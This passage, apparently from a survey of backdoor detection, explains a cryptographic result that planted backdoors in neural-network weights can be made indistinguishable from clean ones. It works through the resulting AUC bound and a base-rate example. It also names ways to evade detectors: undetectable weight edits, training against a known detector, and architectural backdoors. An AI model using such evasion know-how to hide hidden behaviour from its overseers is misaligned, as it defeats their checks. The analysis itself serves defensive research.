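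Cryptography sets a limit on detection from the weights themselves. Childress and colleagues describe a 2022 result by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, that an attacker can edit weights in a way that is computationally indistinguishable from clean ones. Even someone with full access to the network may then be unable to detect the backdoor reliably. As with encryption, the guarantee rests on the assumption that certain mathematical problems take too long to solve. If $f_p$ is a random poisoned network and $f_c$ a random clean one, indistinguishability means that every efficient test $D$ with a yes-or-no answer satisfies

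$$\big|\Pr[D(f_p)=\text{yes}]-\Pr[D(f_c)=\text{yes}]\big| \le \varepsilon$$

for some negligibly small $\varepsilon$. A representation followed by a detector and a threshold is a test of this kind. At any threshold, the share of poisoned networks it flags can therefore exceed the share of clean ones by at most $\varepsilon$, which keeps the AUC at or below $0.5+\varepsilon$. This holds for weights, graphs and probe responses alike, as long as the computation is efficient, and a better common vector space would not help. The result concerns specially constructed backdoors, though, and doesn't imply that ordinary data poisoning is undetectable. Attackers who don't use cryptography can still train their networks against a detector they know.

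In the example with 1 poisoned network in 100, a network that passes the detector has about a 0.1% chance of being poisoned, down from 1%. That reduction applies only to attacks like those the detector was tested on. A network with a cryptographically undetectable backdoor passes as often as a clean one, so passing doesn't make such a backdoor less likely. The same is true of an architectural backdoor if the detector uses only weights, or only probes that don't activate the backdoor.
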